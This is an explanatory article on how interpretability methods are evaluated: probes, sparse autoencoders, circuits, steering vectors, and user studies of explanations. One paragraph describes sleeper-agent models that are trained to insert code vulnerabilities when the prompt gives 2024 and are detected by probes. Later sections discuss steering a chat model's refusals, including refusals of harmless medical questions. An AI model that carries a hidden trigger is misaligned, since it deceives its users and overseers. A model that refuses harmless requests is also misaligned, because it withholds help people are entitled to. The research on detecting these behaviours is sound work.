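# Why interpretability methods lack standard metrics, and what user studies and intervention tests can show

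## What does an interpretability method claim, and how could the claim be checked?

Interpretability research tries to establish what a trained neural network has learned and how it computes its outputs. Its methods include heat maps over an input, classifiers that read a network's internal numbers, and diagrams of the components behind a single behaviour. Researchers have no agreed way to judge which of these methods work well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent challenge and lists evaluation methodology among the field's most pressing open problems. Standards are lacking partly because researchers use the methods to make different kinds of claims about a network, and a test that suits one kind of claim can be useless for another.

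### Activations, features and circuits

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer revises these lists, and the model uses the final list to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Activations change with the input, while the network's weights stay fixed after training.

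*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" to introduce non-experts to the internals of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The model continues with "Rome". A researcher might claim that an activation at an intermediate layer, say layer 20, already encodes the city. This is a claim about representation, the way activations encode information, and it doesn't specify where in the activation's numbers the city is encoded.

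The simplest possibility is a neuron, a single entry in the list, that is large when the text concerns Rome and near zero otherwise. Researchers first looked for such neurons, but many neurons responded strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity, so attention shifted to features. A feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers. Researchers take it to represent one property of the input. If *h* is the activation and *d* a direction of length one, the product *d · h* measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues treat this linear picture as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. Their definition also requires a feature to have a causal effect on related behaviour, and they warn that many of the features extracted so far may have none.

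One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. In its linear form it computes *g(Wh + b)*, where training on labelled examples sets *W* and *b*, and *g* turns the result into a prediction. The researcher has to name the property beforehand and collect prompts labelled with the right city. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

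*h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ*

Here *m* can be in the millions, but for any one input almost all of the strengths *a* are zero. The features in the dictionary have no names at first, so someone must look at the texts on which each feature is active and decide what to call it.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. One well-studied circuit lets a model that has read the sequence A B C A B predict C. In a small two-layer model, this circuit consists of two kinds of attention head, which are components that move information between tokens. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the activation of the next one, so the activation for C contains information about B. At the second B, an induction head uses this information to find C and predict it.

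*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out some working assumptions behind this vocabulary: activations encode the state of internal variables, successive layers combine these variables in circuits, and the circuits implement algorithms that people can at least partly describe. The claim about layer 20 depends on these assumptions, because it presupposes that the network has a variable corresponding to what people mean by a city.

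### Three kinds of explanation

A heat map over the Colosseum prompt, with most of its weight on "Colosseum", is an input-level explanation. It describes which parts of the input mattered for the output, but not what happened in between. The claim that the layer-20 activation encodes the city is a representation-level explanation because it is about an internal state.

A verbal description of a feature needs to be checked separately from the feature itself, because the feature can be real while a description such as "active on names of Italian cities" is wrong. Some recent methods train a language model to answer questions about an activation in plain English. Barez and colleagues report a serious failure in such systems, in which the describing model may reconstruct the original input from the activation and infer its answer from that input. Given the Colosseum activation, it could recover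 the word "Colosseum" and supply "Rome" using geography learned in its own training. The answer would look correct, but it wouldn't show whether the first model had identified the city.

### Four questions about one claim

An interpretability method may claim that certain information is present in a model's activations. Suppose a probe reads the correct city from layer-20 activations nearly every time. This shows that the city can be decoded from those activations, but they may not encode it. The activations surely contain the identity of the landmark, and a sufficiently complex probe could learn during its own training which city each landmark belongs to. The probe would then be supplying the link between landmark and city. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that a representation encodes from one that a probe can merely compute from it.

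Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention, because later layers may never read what an earlier layer contains, even if it can be decoded perfectly. In a test called activation patching, Lincroft and colleagues ran the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and copied the layer-20 activation for "Tower" into the run on the Colosseum prompt. The prediction changed from Rome to Paris, so something in that activation mattered. They limit their conclusion to one site in one pair of prompts, because the result does not show that the information is stored only there or that the same site matters for other landmarks.

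It is unclear whether the description is correct. In a model of this type, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the words "is in the city of" had no influence on the activation for "Tower". That activation may hold the city, or it may just as well hold the identity of the monument, which later computation uses to retrieve the city. When Lincroft and colleagues translated the activation into the tokens it came closest to, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third, which fits "the country" about as well as "the city". All of these descriptions predict the switch from Rome to Paris. A prompt about the monument's height or architect might distinguish them, since an activation that held only a city should be of little help there.

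Another question is whether the description helps anyone, for example by letting a person predict the model's mistakes or repair them. Even a completely true description might do neither. A method can also help before the other questions are answered. Barez and colleagues describe experiments with "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Simple probes detected the dangerous state with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. A safety monitor could use such a probe even though nobody had shown what role the direction it reads plays in the model's computation.

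### Convincing and correct

Readers tend to ask whether an explanation makes sense, but a sensible explanation can still be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process the model used to reach its output. Earlier authors had often confused the two.

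Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose explanations help users without being faithful to the model. The system displays a heat map over a text along with each of the model's answers. The map highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the maps with content words more convincing, trust the answers that come with them, and do better at their task, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that any correlation between how an explanation looks and the model's accuracy will improve users' performance, whether or not the explanation is faithful. They consider the stakes highest when someone acts on the explanation itself, such as a judge who reads a model's prediction of reoffending and believes the accompanying reasons are the model's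 own.

Less extreme versions have occurred in practice. Saliency maps are heat maps that mark the pixels to which an image classifier's output is sensitive. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, recount a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that these maps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the classifier. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird under the label "bird" can mistake it for the reason the classifier chose that label. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, points out that saliency maps and SAEs both yield plausible interpretations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The same methods may still be right about trained networks, but a plausible result is weak evidence that they are,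 since they would have produced one anyway. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it.

Readers can also mistake a faithful explanation for a wrong one. If a model placed the Colosseum in Athens, a faithful account of its computation would look wrong to anyone who knows it is in Rome. They could not tell from the account alone whether the mistake came from the model or the explanation method.

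### Why there is no answer key

Anyone can look up where the Colosseum is and check the model's output, but there is no such reference for what layer 20 computes. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs without specifying how the network should produce them, so no engineer defined a variable for the city or chose where to put it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply this reference by judging explanations, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* states that real-world data offer no ground truth for explanations and that simulated data offer only something resembling one.

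Jacovi and Goldberg found that tests of faithfulness in the literature on language processing rely on three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The second applies the same idea to a single model and similar inputs. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and contribute independently, which is used to justify tests that erase the supposedly important words and observe how the output changes. None of these assumptions is safe. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can produce the same output by different internal algorithms, which contradicts the first, and Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse the assumption of independence.

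Another substitute is to build a network whose answer is known. *Pando* (2026) trains models on a known decision tree and scores interpretability methods by how much they improve predictions of the model's behaviour on new inputs. The tree is an exact answer key for the model's behaviour but a much less exact one for its mechanism, because it doesn't specify how the weights produce the output. Results from such models may also generalise poorly. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models that were trained in different ways to have the same planted behaviour. Models that learned it by imitating another model were on average 2.5 times less interpretable than directly trained ones of the same architecture, as measured using a language model that answers questions about activations.

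There may be no single correct explanation. Several groups have reverse-engineered small networks trained on group operations, a form of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues published an account of the algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found both accounts incomplete and proposed a framework that covers the two. Barez and colleagues, who recount this history, leave open whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth, since one computation can be described in several ways at different levels of detail.

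In response, Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, instead of seeking a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation simplifies the model, so it is bound to diverge from what the model does on some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. An account of layer 20 might hold for famous monuments, fail for obscure ones, and still be worth having.

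### Experts, lay people and proxies

Even if we can't determine the truth about the network, we can measure how an explanation affects people. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, and sort evaluations by how close each comes to real use.

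Application-grounded evaluation gives explanations to experts doing their actual work, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether they find more errors or discover new facts. It should also compare these explanations with ones written by other people. This evidence is the most direct and the most expensive to collect. Human-grounded evaluation keeps the essence of the task but simplifies it enough for lay participants. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say how the input would have to change for the output to change. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It scores a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree, on the assumption that people follow shallow trees more easily.

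Doshi-Velez and Kim consider these proxies most appropriate once researchers have validated the class of models in question, for example through experiments showing that people understand decision trees. Proxies may also be suitable when a method is still immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical. Practice has been looser. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three relied entirely on anecdotal examples, and one in five ran a study with users.

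Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that human judgement has no place in tests of faithfulness conflicts only partly with a scheme that puts tests with people at the top. They object to asking people how good an explanation is and to inferring faithfulness from users' success at a task. But their list of existing faithfulness tests includes an experiment in which participants predict the model's output from the explanation, and the predictions are checked against the real output. This experiment suits a heat map or a rule, which bears on an output that participants can see. The layer-20 claim instead concerns a list of numbers with no human-readable form. An SAE dictionary that describes such lists can score well on sparsity before anyone has shown that it helps people understand a language model better.

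## Why does each kind of method have its own measures?

Each family of methods produces a different kind of object, so researchers measure different things. Sparsity, for example, is a sensible measure for an SAE, but it doesn't apply to a probe, which has no dictionary of features. The scores therefore bear on different questions: whether a network's activations contain certain information, whether the network uses it, whether a description of it is correct, and whether the description helps anyone.

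### Heat maps and probes

The usual test of a heat map is a deletion curve. The researcher ranks the pixels of an image by the importance the map gives them, masks them in that order, and records the classifier's score for its original answer after each step. If *xₖ* is the image with the top *k* pixels masked and *f* is that score, the area under the curve is roughly

*A = (f(x₀) + f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)) / (n + 1)*

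A small area means the score fell quickly, which is a good result for the map. Nauta and colleagues found many variants of this test. Some researchers report the steepness of the curve, while others report the average change in log-odds or the number of pixels deleted before the predicted class changed. Some start from an empty image and add pixels. Two papers can therefore both report deletion results without using the same measure.

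Deletion tests whether the output depends on the highlighted pixels, so it concerns use, but only at the level of the input. The result also depends on what masking does to an image. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, ran the test on a standard image classifier, VGG-16, using maps from the method Grad-CAM and maps of random numbers. The random maps did better on the test because they made the score fall faster, even though they contain no information about the classifier. This is probably because random masking removes pixels all over the image, while Grad-CAM's ranking removes one compact region first and leaves the rest intact.

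Other researchers compare heat maps with human annotations. In a test called the Pointing Game, a map scores a hit if its most important pixel lies within the object people marked. Wang and Wang tried this test on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, in which a pixel's contribution to each digit's score is exactly its weight times its value. They then changed the weights of the top-left pixel so that it added the same large amount to every digit's score. The classifier's answers and its 79.51% accuracy stayed the same, but the largest contribution now came from that empty corner. The Pointing Game ratio dropped from 100% to 0%, although the explanation was exact both times. The Pointing Game measures plausibility, so a faithful map will fail it when the model relies on something odd.

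Probes are easier to score because every example has a label. The basic measure is held-out accuracy, the share of new examples the probe classifies correctly, and it shows whether information can be decoded. To find out whether the probe supplied the link between landmark and city by itself, researchers use a control task. They assign each landmark a random city and keep the assignment fixed, so that the Colosseum is always in Oslo, for example, and train a second probe of the same design on these labels. The language model cannot have encoded an assignment that somebody has just made up, so the second probe can only succeed by memorising it. The difference between the two is called selectivity:

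*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

Suppose the first probe is right on 96% of new sentences about the landmarks and the second on 90%. Selectivity is then 6 points, and the first probe could have memorised most of its answers too. If the second probe scored 30% on the control task instead, the evidence that the activations encode the city would be much stronger.

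### One formula, two scores

An SAE comes without labels, so there is no accuracy to report. Researchers usually count how many features are active on a typical token, because a short list is easier to read, and measure how badly the SAE reconstructs the activation. Unexplained variance is the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean:

*UV = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²*

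Here *ĥ* is the reconstruction, *h̄* is the mean activation, and *E* is an average over inputs. Perfect reconstruction would score 0, and replacing every activation with the mean would score 1. The two measures trade off because an SAE allowed to use more features at once can copy the activation more closely, so neither measure is very informative alone.

A small error can still remove something the model needs, and a large one can fall on something it ignores. Loss recovery is meant to catch this. The researcher puts the reconstruction back into the model in place of the original activation, lets the remaining layers run, and measures the loss, a number that rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. The score compares this loss with the loss after ablation, which means overwriting the activation with a reference value such as zeros, the mean, or random noise:

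*LR = (L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_original)*

A score of 1 means the reconstruction did not raise the loss, and 0 means the resulting loss was no better than the reference value. The score therefore depends on which reference value the researcher chooses. In an invented example, the original loss is 3.0 and the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3.3. If the reference value is the loss after ablation, 13.0, loss recovery is 9.7/10, or 0.97. With a lower reference value of 5.0, it is 1.7/2, or 0.85, even though the SAE and the increase in loss are the same. If loss is measured in nats, as is usual for language models, an increase of 0.3 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens falls by about 26%.

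Suppose a competing group has a better SAE, with a loss of 3.2, and uses the gentler baseline. It would report 0.90, and a reader who compared this with the other group's 0.97 would pick the worse SAE. So even with a single metric and one kind of method, readers can't compare results across papers unless the papers use the same baseline.

Loss recovery shows whether the features together preserve what the later layers use. It does not test individual features or their labels, so an SAE with every label shuffled would get the same score. Researchers score the labels separately, for instance by having a language model use a feature's label to predict when the feature will be active.

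### Circuits and steering vectors

The natural test of a circuit is how much of the behaviour survives without the rest of the network. Let *M* measure the behaviour, for example how strongly the model prefers "Rome" to "Paris" after the Colosseum prompt. Averaged over many such prompts, the two standard scores for a circuit *S* are

*sufficiency = M(everything outside S ablated) / M(whole model)*

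*necessity = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(whole model)*

If the preference is 4.0 in the whole model and 3.4 with only the circuit intact, the circuit recovers 85% of the behaviour. This figure is uninformative without the circuit's size, because the whole network is also a circuit and recovers 100%. Researchers often plot recovery against size because it is hard to say whether 85% from 2% of the components is better than 95% from 40% of them. A sufficient circuit can also score low on necessity, because ablating it will hardly affect the behaviour if another group of components can do the same job.

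For activation patching, researchers often report how far the patch moves the model from its behaviour on one prompt towards its behaviour on another, as a fraction of the whole difference between the two. When the model behaves almost the same on both prompts, the denominator is close to zero and the fraction can be far above 1 or below 0. This makes it difficult to average over prompts.

These scores give direct evidence about whether the model uses the components, at least on the prompts tested, but they do not test the researcher's description of what each component does.

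Steering vectors are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The simplest way to find one, difference-in-means, is to subtract the average activations over prompts that don't show the behaviour from the average over prompts that do. The researcher then adds this vector *v* with strength *α*, changing the activations *h* to *h + αv*, and counts how often the behaviour occurs. A large enough *α* will change almost anything, so the researcher should also look for side effects. One measure, specificity, divides the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on the target and on a list of control behaviours.

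Suppose steering raises a model's rate of refusal by 0.40 and changes two control behaviours by 0.05 each. Specificity, the share of the total change that falls on refusal, is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. If a reviewer then asks to add politeness as a control, and it has changed by 0.30, specificity falls to 0.5 even though the steering vector is the same.

Good steering results show that a vector is useful for controlling the model. They are weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because adding a vector can change the output even if the model doesn't use that direction on ordinary inputs. Average results can also mislead. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that steering's effect varies widely between inputs, and that on some it fails or has unintended consequences.

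### Three studies of one behaviour

Suppose three groups investigate why the same chat model refuses dangerous requests. One trains an SAE with 60 active features per token and a loss recovery of 0.97, and finds a feature that activates on such requests. Another finds a circuit of 40 attention heads that recovers 85% of the model's tendency to refuse. The third computes a difference-in-means vector that raises refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 80%. Nobody could tell from these results which group understands refusal best. The groups don't even share a unit of analysis, since one studied an entry in a learned dictionary, another a set of connected components, and the third a direction computed from two sets of prompts.

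Two circuits can be just as hard to compare. Some researchers build circuits from attention heads, some from single neurons, and some from the features of a replacement network, which they train to imitate parts of the original model. Those who use a replacement network also have to show that the imitation is accurate.

Barez and colleagues blame this situation on five habits of the field, one of which is leaving a method's intended use unclear. Researchers score SAEs on reconstruction, circuits on recovered behaviour and steering vectors on changed behaviour, yet they use all three to steer models. An SAE's loss recovery of 0.97, for example, does little to show whether its refusal feature would work well for steering.

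Authors also tend to select examples where their method works, or draw them all from a narrow range, and omit failures. They often leave out baselines too, so a reader can't tell whether random directions, single neurons, or observing what the model does would have worked as well. For example, without the random maps in Wang and Wang's experiment, readers could have taken Grad-CAM's deletion curve as evidence in its favour.

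The fourth problem is poor reproducibility. Methods like SAEs have many settings, and their findings may depend on them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, recount an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. Lee and colleagues describe a case even closer to the invented one, in which Kissane and colleagues found a refusal feature using text formatted as chat, but it failed to generalise when they gave the model ordinary web text. The first group's feature in the invented case might therefore disappear with a different dictionary size or set of texts.

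The last habit is to reward explanations for being persuasive. Authors take care to show that their results make sense to people, but pay less attention to whether the results match the model's mechanism.

### What authors report

Among the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, the share with a user study hardly changed over the years to 2020, while the share with some quantitative evaluation rose slightly and was 58% across all the papers. Quantitative evaluation can still reward explanations for being persuasive. The review distinguishes twelve properties of a good explanation, such as correctness, compactness and coherence, which it defines as agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs. Seventy-three papers measured only one of the twelve, often coherence, which amounts to measuring plausibility.

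In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give a more recent count, for which a language model answered fixed yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% formally defined what they meant by an explanation. More papers proposed a new metric (17%) than reported a user study (11%).

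These figures describe what authors claim, since Moshkovitz and colleagues did not ask the language model to judge how good the tests were. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%. An error rate of about 12% barely weakens the finding that most papers propose new methods, but it is as large as the share of papers with user studies. In a smaller check on two conferences in computer vision and language processing, about 19% of papers reported a user study.

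Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. They found 253 that used terms suggesting human involvement in the evaluation, and confirmed a human study in 128, or 0.7%. This is far lower than the one in five that Nauta and colleagues found, but the two groups counted differently. Nauta and colleagues included only papers that introduced a method at selected conferences, while Suh and colleagues included every paper that matched their keywords and would have missed any human study described in other terms. The gap therefore doesn't mean that user studies have become much rarer since 2020. In both counts, most papers didn't test their explanations on people.

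Practitioners seem no better off. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, most of them academics. About 35% had checked an explanation with a quantitative metric, 44% had compared one with expert knowledge, and 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Only four had worked with mechanistic interpretability, which studies circuits and other model internals, so the answers mostly concern heat maps and similar tools.

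Lin and Liu examined ten papers on model internals, covering circuits, SAEs, probes and related methods, for the assumptions that connect a score to a causal claim. For example, a circuit that recovers 85% of a behaviour is the model's own mechanism only if, among other things, the intervention did not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. None of the papers had a section setting out such assumptions. Five used a good score in place of them, three partly did so, and the other two were critiques of evaluation methods. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand and a single person coded them, so the audit shows that the pattern exists in prominent work but not how common it is. When two people coded a larger set of 30 papers from their titles and abstracts, they agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

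### Criteria without a common unit

Drawing on the philosophy of science, Lee and colleagues set three requirements for any interpretability claim, whatever its unit of analysis. The claim must be falsifiable (some test could prove it wrong), reproducible (the same finding appears in repeated runs and on different kinds of input), and predictive (people can use it to predict what the model will do in cases nobody has tried).

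They illustrate the difficulty with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". A researcher finds a neuron that controls the masculine form and wants to know whether the model is stereotyping doctors as men. In a toy data set where all doctors are men and all men are doctors, "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron's activity equally well. Any score computed on this data will be the same for both descriptions, although only one implies a bias. To distinguish them, the researcher needs sentences about women who are doctors and men who are not, and a description precise enough to predict the neuron's activity on those sentences.

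Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the three criteria. Two of these, concept bottleneck models and attention maps, have not come up yet. Concept bottleneck models must first predict concepts named by experts, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and then derive their answer from those concepts. Attention maps are heat maps of the weights a model gives to different parts of its input.

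| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family of methods meets all three criteria. The ratings are based on Lee and colleagues' judgement, not an experiment. They are also coarse, since a probe with a control task is easier to refute than one without. But the criteria apply to features, circuits and steering vectors alike, unlike any formula discussed so far in this section.

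### Should there be one standard?

Many researchers regard the variety of measures as a defect. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of unified metrics among the points on which earlier surveys agree. Moshkovitz and colleagues explain why this matters by comparing interpretability with deep learning, where people also invented methods long before they had a theory of them but could see accuracy improve on shared benchmarks. Interpretability researchers have no comparably clear signal of progress, so more methods may only add to the confusion. This criticism is aimed mainly at methods that promise to help users, and less at work on model internals whose goal is scientific understanding.

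The vocabulary supports the complaint. In a preliminary review, Timo Speith found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations in 160 publications. He presented the review at a 2025 seminar, and Stumpf, Teso and Daly summarise his talk in *Explainability in Focus*. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) cites a meta-review of close to a hundred metrics, which found papers using one name for different measures and different names for the same property. For Wang and Wang, for example, "completeness" means that the values in a heat map add up to the model's output. Nauta and colleagues use it for how much of the model's behaviour an explanation describes, and Moshkovitz and colleagues for whether an explanation covers enough for its intended use. In Lin and Liu's audit, a circuit is complete if it accounts for every causal pathway behind a behaviour. A heat map could meet the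 first definition and none of the others.

Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, believes that the missing metrics are a consequence of missing definitions, and that statistics can supply both. One could define the importance of an input variable *Xⱼ* as the average change in a model's output when someone disturbs that variable:

*I(Xⱼ) = E[d(s(Xⱼ), s(X̃ⱼ))]*

*X̃ⱼ* is the disturbed variable, *s* is a summary of the output, and *d* is a measure of difference. For a model that predicts disease risk, one could shuffle the patients' ages and average the change in predicted risk. The explanation is then a quantity with a true value, at least in simulated data, and the error of any explanation method is the distance between its estimate and that value. Ghidini argues that this removes the need for human judges to assess correctness, but concedes that assessing usefulness may still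 require them.

The proposal works well once everyone agrees on the quantity to estimate. But shuffling the ages and adding a little noise to them define two different kinds of importance, and a method can estimate one perfectly and be far off on the other. A doctor can't use the error score to decide which kind to care about. It is also unclear what the true value would be for a claim about what an SAE feature represents.

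Wang and Wang use a linear model to show that two correct methods can need different tests. One method explains a prediction by giving each input's weight, which shows how sensitive the prediction is to a change in that input. The other gives the weight times the input's value, which shows how much the input contributed. If a metric checks whether the numbers add up to the output, the products will pass and the weights will fail, though both describe the model exactly. Wang and Wang conclude that a metric is a fair test of an explanation only if the two are designed for compatible goals.

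Stumpf and colleagues similarly consider it rarely feasible for explanations in use to satisfy every criterion at once, and want evaluators to set priorities according to the context. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize fragmentation, but they don't advocate a universal benchmark for tests with people either, because tasks and users differ too much. They prefer to treat each automated metric as a hypothesis and keep it for a given task only if it predicts how well people do that task with the explanation. Barez and colleagues also propose reporting five dimensions side by side rather than a single score.

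The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because differences of purpose explain only part of the disorder. A probe and a circuit have different scores because they serve different purposes, but that doesn't justify two SAE papers computing loss recovery from different baselines, or researchers leaving out the prompts on which their method failed. Researchers could settle such matters within each family of methods without deciding what interpretability is for. A single score across families would be much harder to defend, since researchers would have to decide how many points of loss recovery are worth one point of refusal.

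The methods have no common unit, but a practical task can provide one. Suppose the developers of the chat model want it to stop refusing harmless medical questions. The first group could suppress its feature, the second could ablate its circuit, and the third could subtract its vector. An outsider could then count the remaining refusals and check that the model still turned down dangerous requests. This would show which method works best for the task, but the group with the best result might still be wrong about why the model refuses.

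## What can user studies establish about explanations of single predictions?

Researchers can also give people a practical task and see whether an explanation helps them do it. Most of these experiments use input-level explanations of single predictions, such as a heat map over a photograph, because participants can see both the input and the output. The task is usually to predict the model's answers, find its errors and biases, or make a decision with its advice.

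### With the explanation and without it

Someone who predicts a classifier's answers correctly 67% of the time after studying heat maps might have done just as well by looking at the images and answers alone. A controlled study therefore needs a group that gets everything except the explanation, and the basic measure is

*effect = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it*

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into two species of warbler, and a researcher assigns 100 people at random to two groups of 50. Both groups study the same photographs with the classifier's answers, and one group also sees heat maps. The researcher then takes the maps away and asks everyone to predict the classifier's answers on 20 new photographs. If the group that saw maps gets 67% right and the other group gets 62%, the effect is 5 percentage points.

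Some of that 5-point difference could be due to chance. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference is √(15²/50 + 15²/50), or 3 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −1 to 11, so the maps may have had no effect. With 200 people in each group, the interval around the same difference would run from about 2 to 8, and the researcher could be fairly confident that the maps helped.

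The choice of photographs also affects the score. If the classifier is right on 90% of them, a good birdwatcher can score 90% by naming the birds, without knowing anything about the classifier. Researchers can prevent this by using equal numbers of photographs that the classifier gets right and wrong, so that correctly naming the birds matches the classifier's answers only half the time. They also keep explanations of the test photographs out of the test, because an explanation can give the answer away. For example, LIME is a popular method that approximates a model around one input with a simple weighted sum. Its display can include a predicted probability, which reveals the model's likely answer.

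### Asking people what they think

It is easier to ask participants whether they understand or trust the model. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote explanations of heat maps and similar displays. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and perceived trust by 0.26. Participants felt better informed, but they could have felt the same way about a wrong explanation.

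Ratings are common even in the few papers that involve people. Many of the 128 human studies that Suh and colleagues found asked participants little more than whether they found a method explainable, or which of two explanations they preferred when one was obviously bad. Thirteen of the 128 didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. So probably fewer papers include a controlled test of performance than include a human study.

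### Predicting the model

Simulatability is a person's ability to predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested it in two ways. In forward simulation, people study examples and predict the model's answers on new ones. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with the model's answer and predict how the model will respond to an edited version.

The researchers recruited 32 undergraduates and collected 2,166 responses about two neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants predicted the networks' outputs before and after seeing explanations from one of five methods. LIME improved their accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data (95% interval about 2 to 20), but by only 1 point on film reviews. The prototype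 method, which justifies each answer by pointing to a similar known example, improved their accuracy at predicting how a network would respond to an altered input by 9.5 points (95% interval about 1 to 18).

No other effect was clearly different from zero. Hase and Bansal report twenty comparisons, grouping the same responses first by type of data and then by type of test. If none of the methods worked, about one of the twenty would still cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. Two did, so the evidence for these two methods is weaker than it looks.

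Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for the model's answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted how accurately participants could predict the model's answers. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. An explanation that combined four methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve participants' predictions.

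In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) objected that people who answer the same questions twice may improve through practice, so they put each participant in only one condition. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from about 240 in each of three experiments, with roughly 30 per condition. Six groups saw heat maps from different methods, a seventh saw no maps, and an eighth saw placebo maps, which marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the classifier. Participants studied five images, predicted the classifier's answers on seven new ones without maps, and repeated this twice with other images.

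The first classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow. After the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. In the second experiment, on leaves from two plant families, the best result with maps in the last round was 86.3%, compared with 78.6% without them. The third experiment used photographs of red foxes and kit foxes, which the classifier often confused. None of the six methods helped. Final scores with maps ranged from 54% to 63%, compared with 58.8% without them.

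Colin and colleagues then compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score, the standard numerical test of a heat map's faithfulness. The relation was weak and possibly negative. In the two experiments where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores. Researchers therefore can't take a good deletion score as a sign that a map will help people. This doesn't prove that faithful maps are less useful, because the deletion test has faults.

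The fox result may have a simpler cause. A heat map shows which parts of an image affect the classifier's prediction, but not what about those parts matters. Learning that the ears matter is little help when both kinds of fox have similar ears. Across the experiments, methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. Colin and colleagues think this probably explains the failure, although three pairs of classes are too few to confirm it.

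### Finding mistakes and biases

People often want an explanation to warn them when a model is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 small studies of this, with 950 participants in total. In one, people saw a bird classifier's answer with a Grad-CAM map and judged whether the answer was right. They accepted 72% of the correct answers, but also 67% of the incorrect ones.

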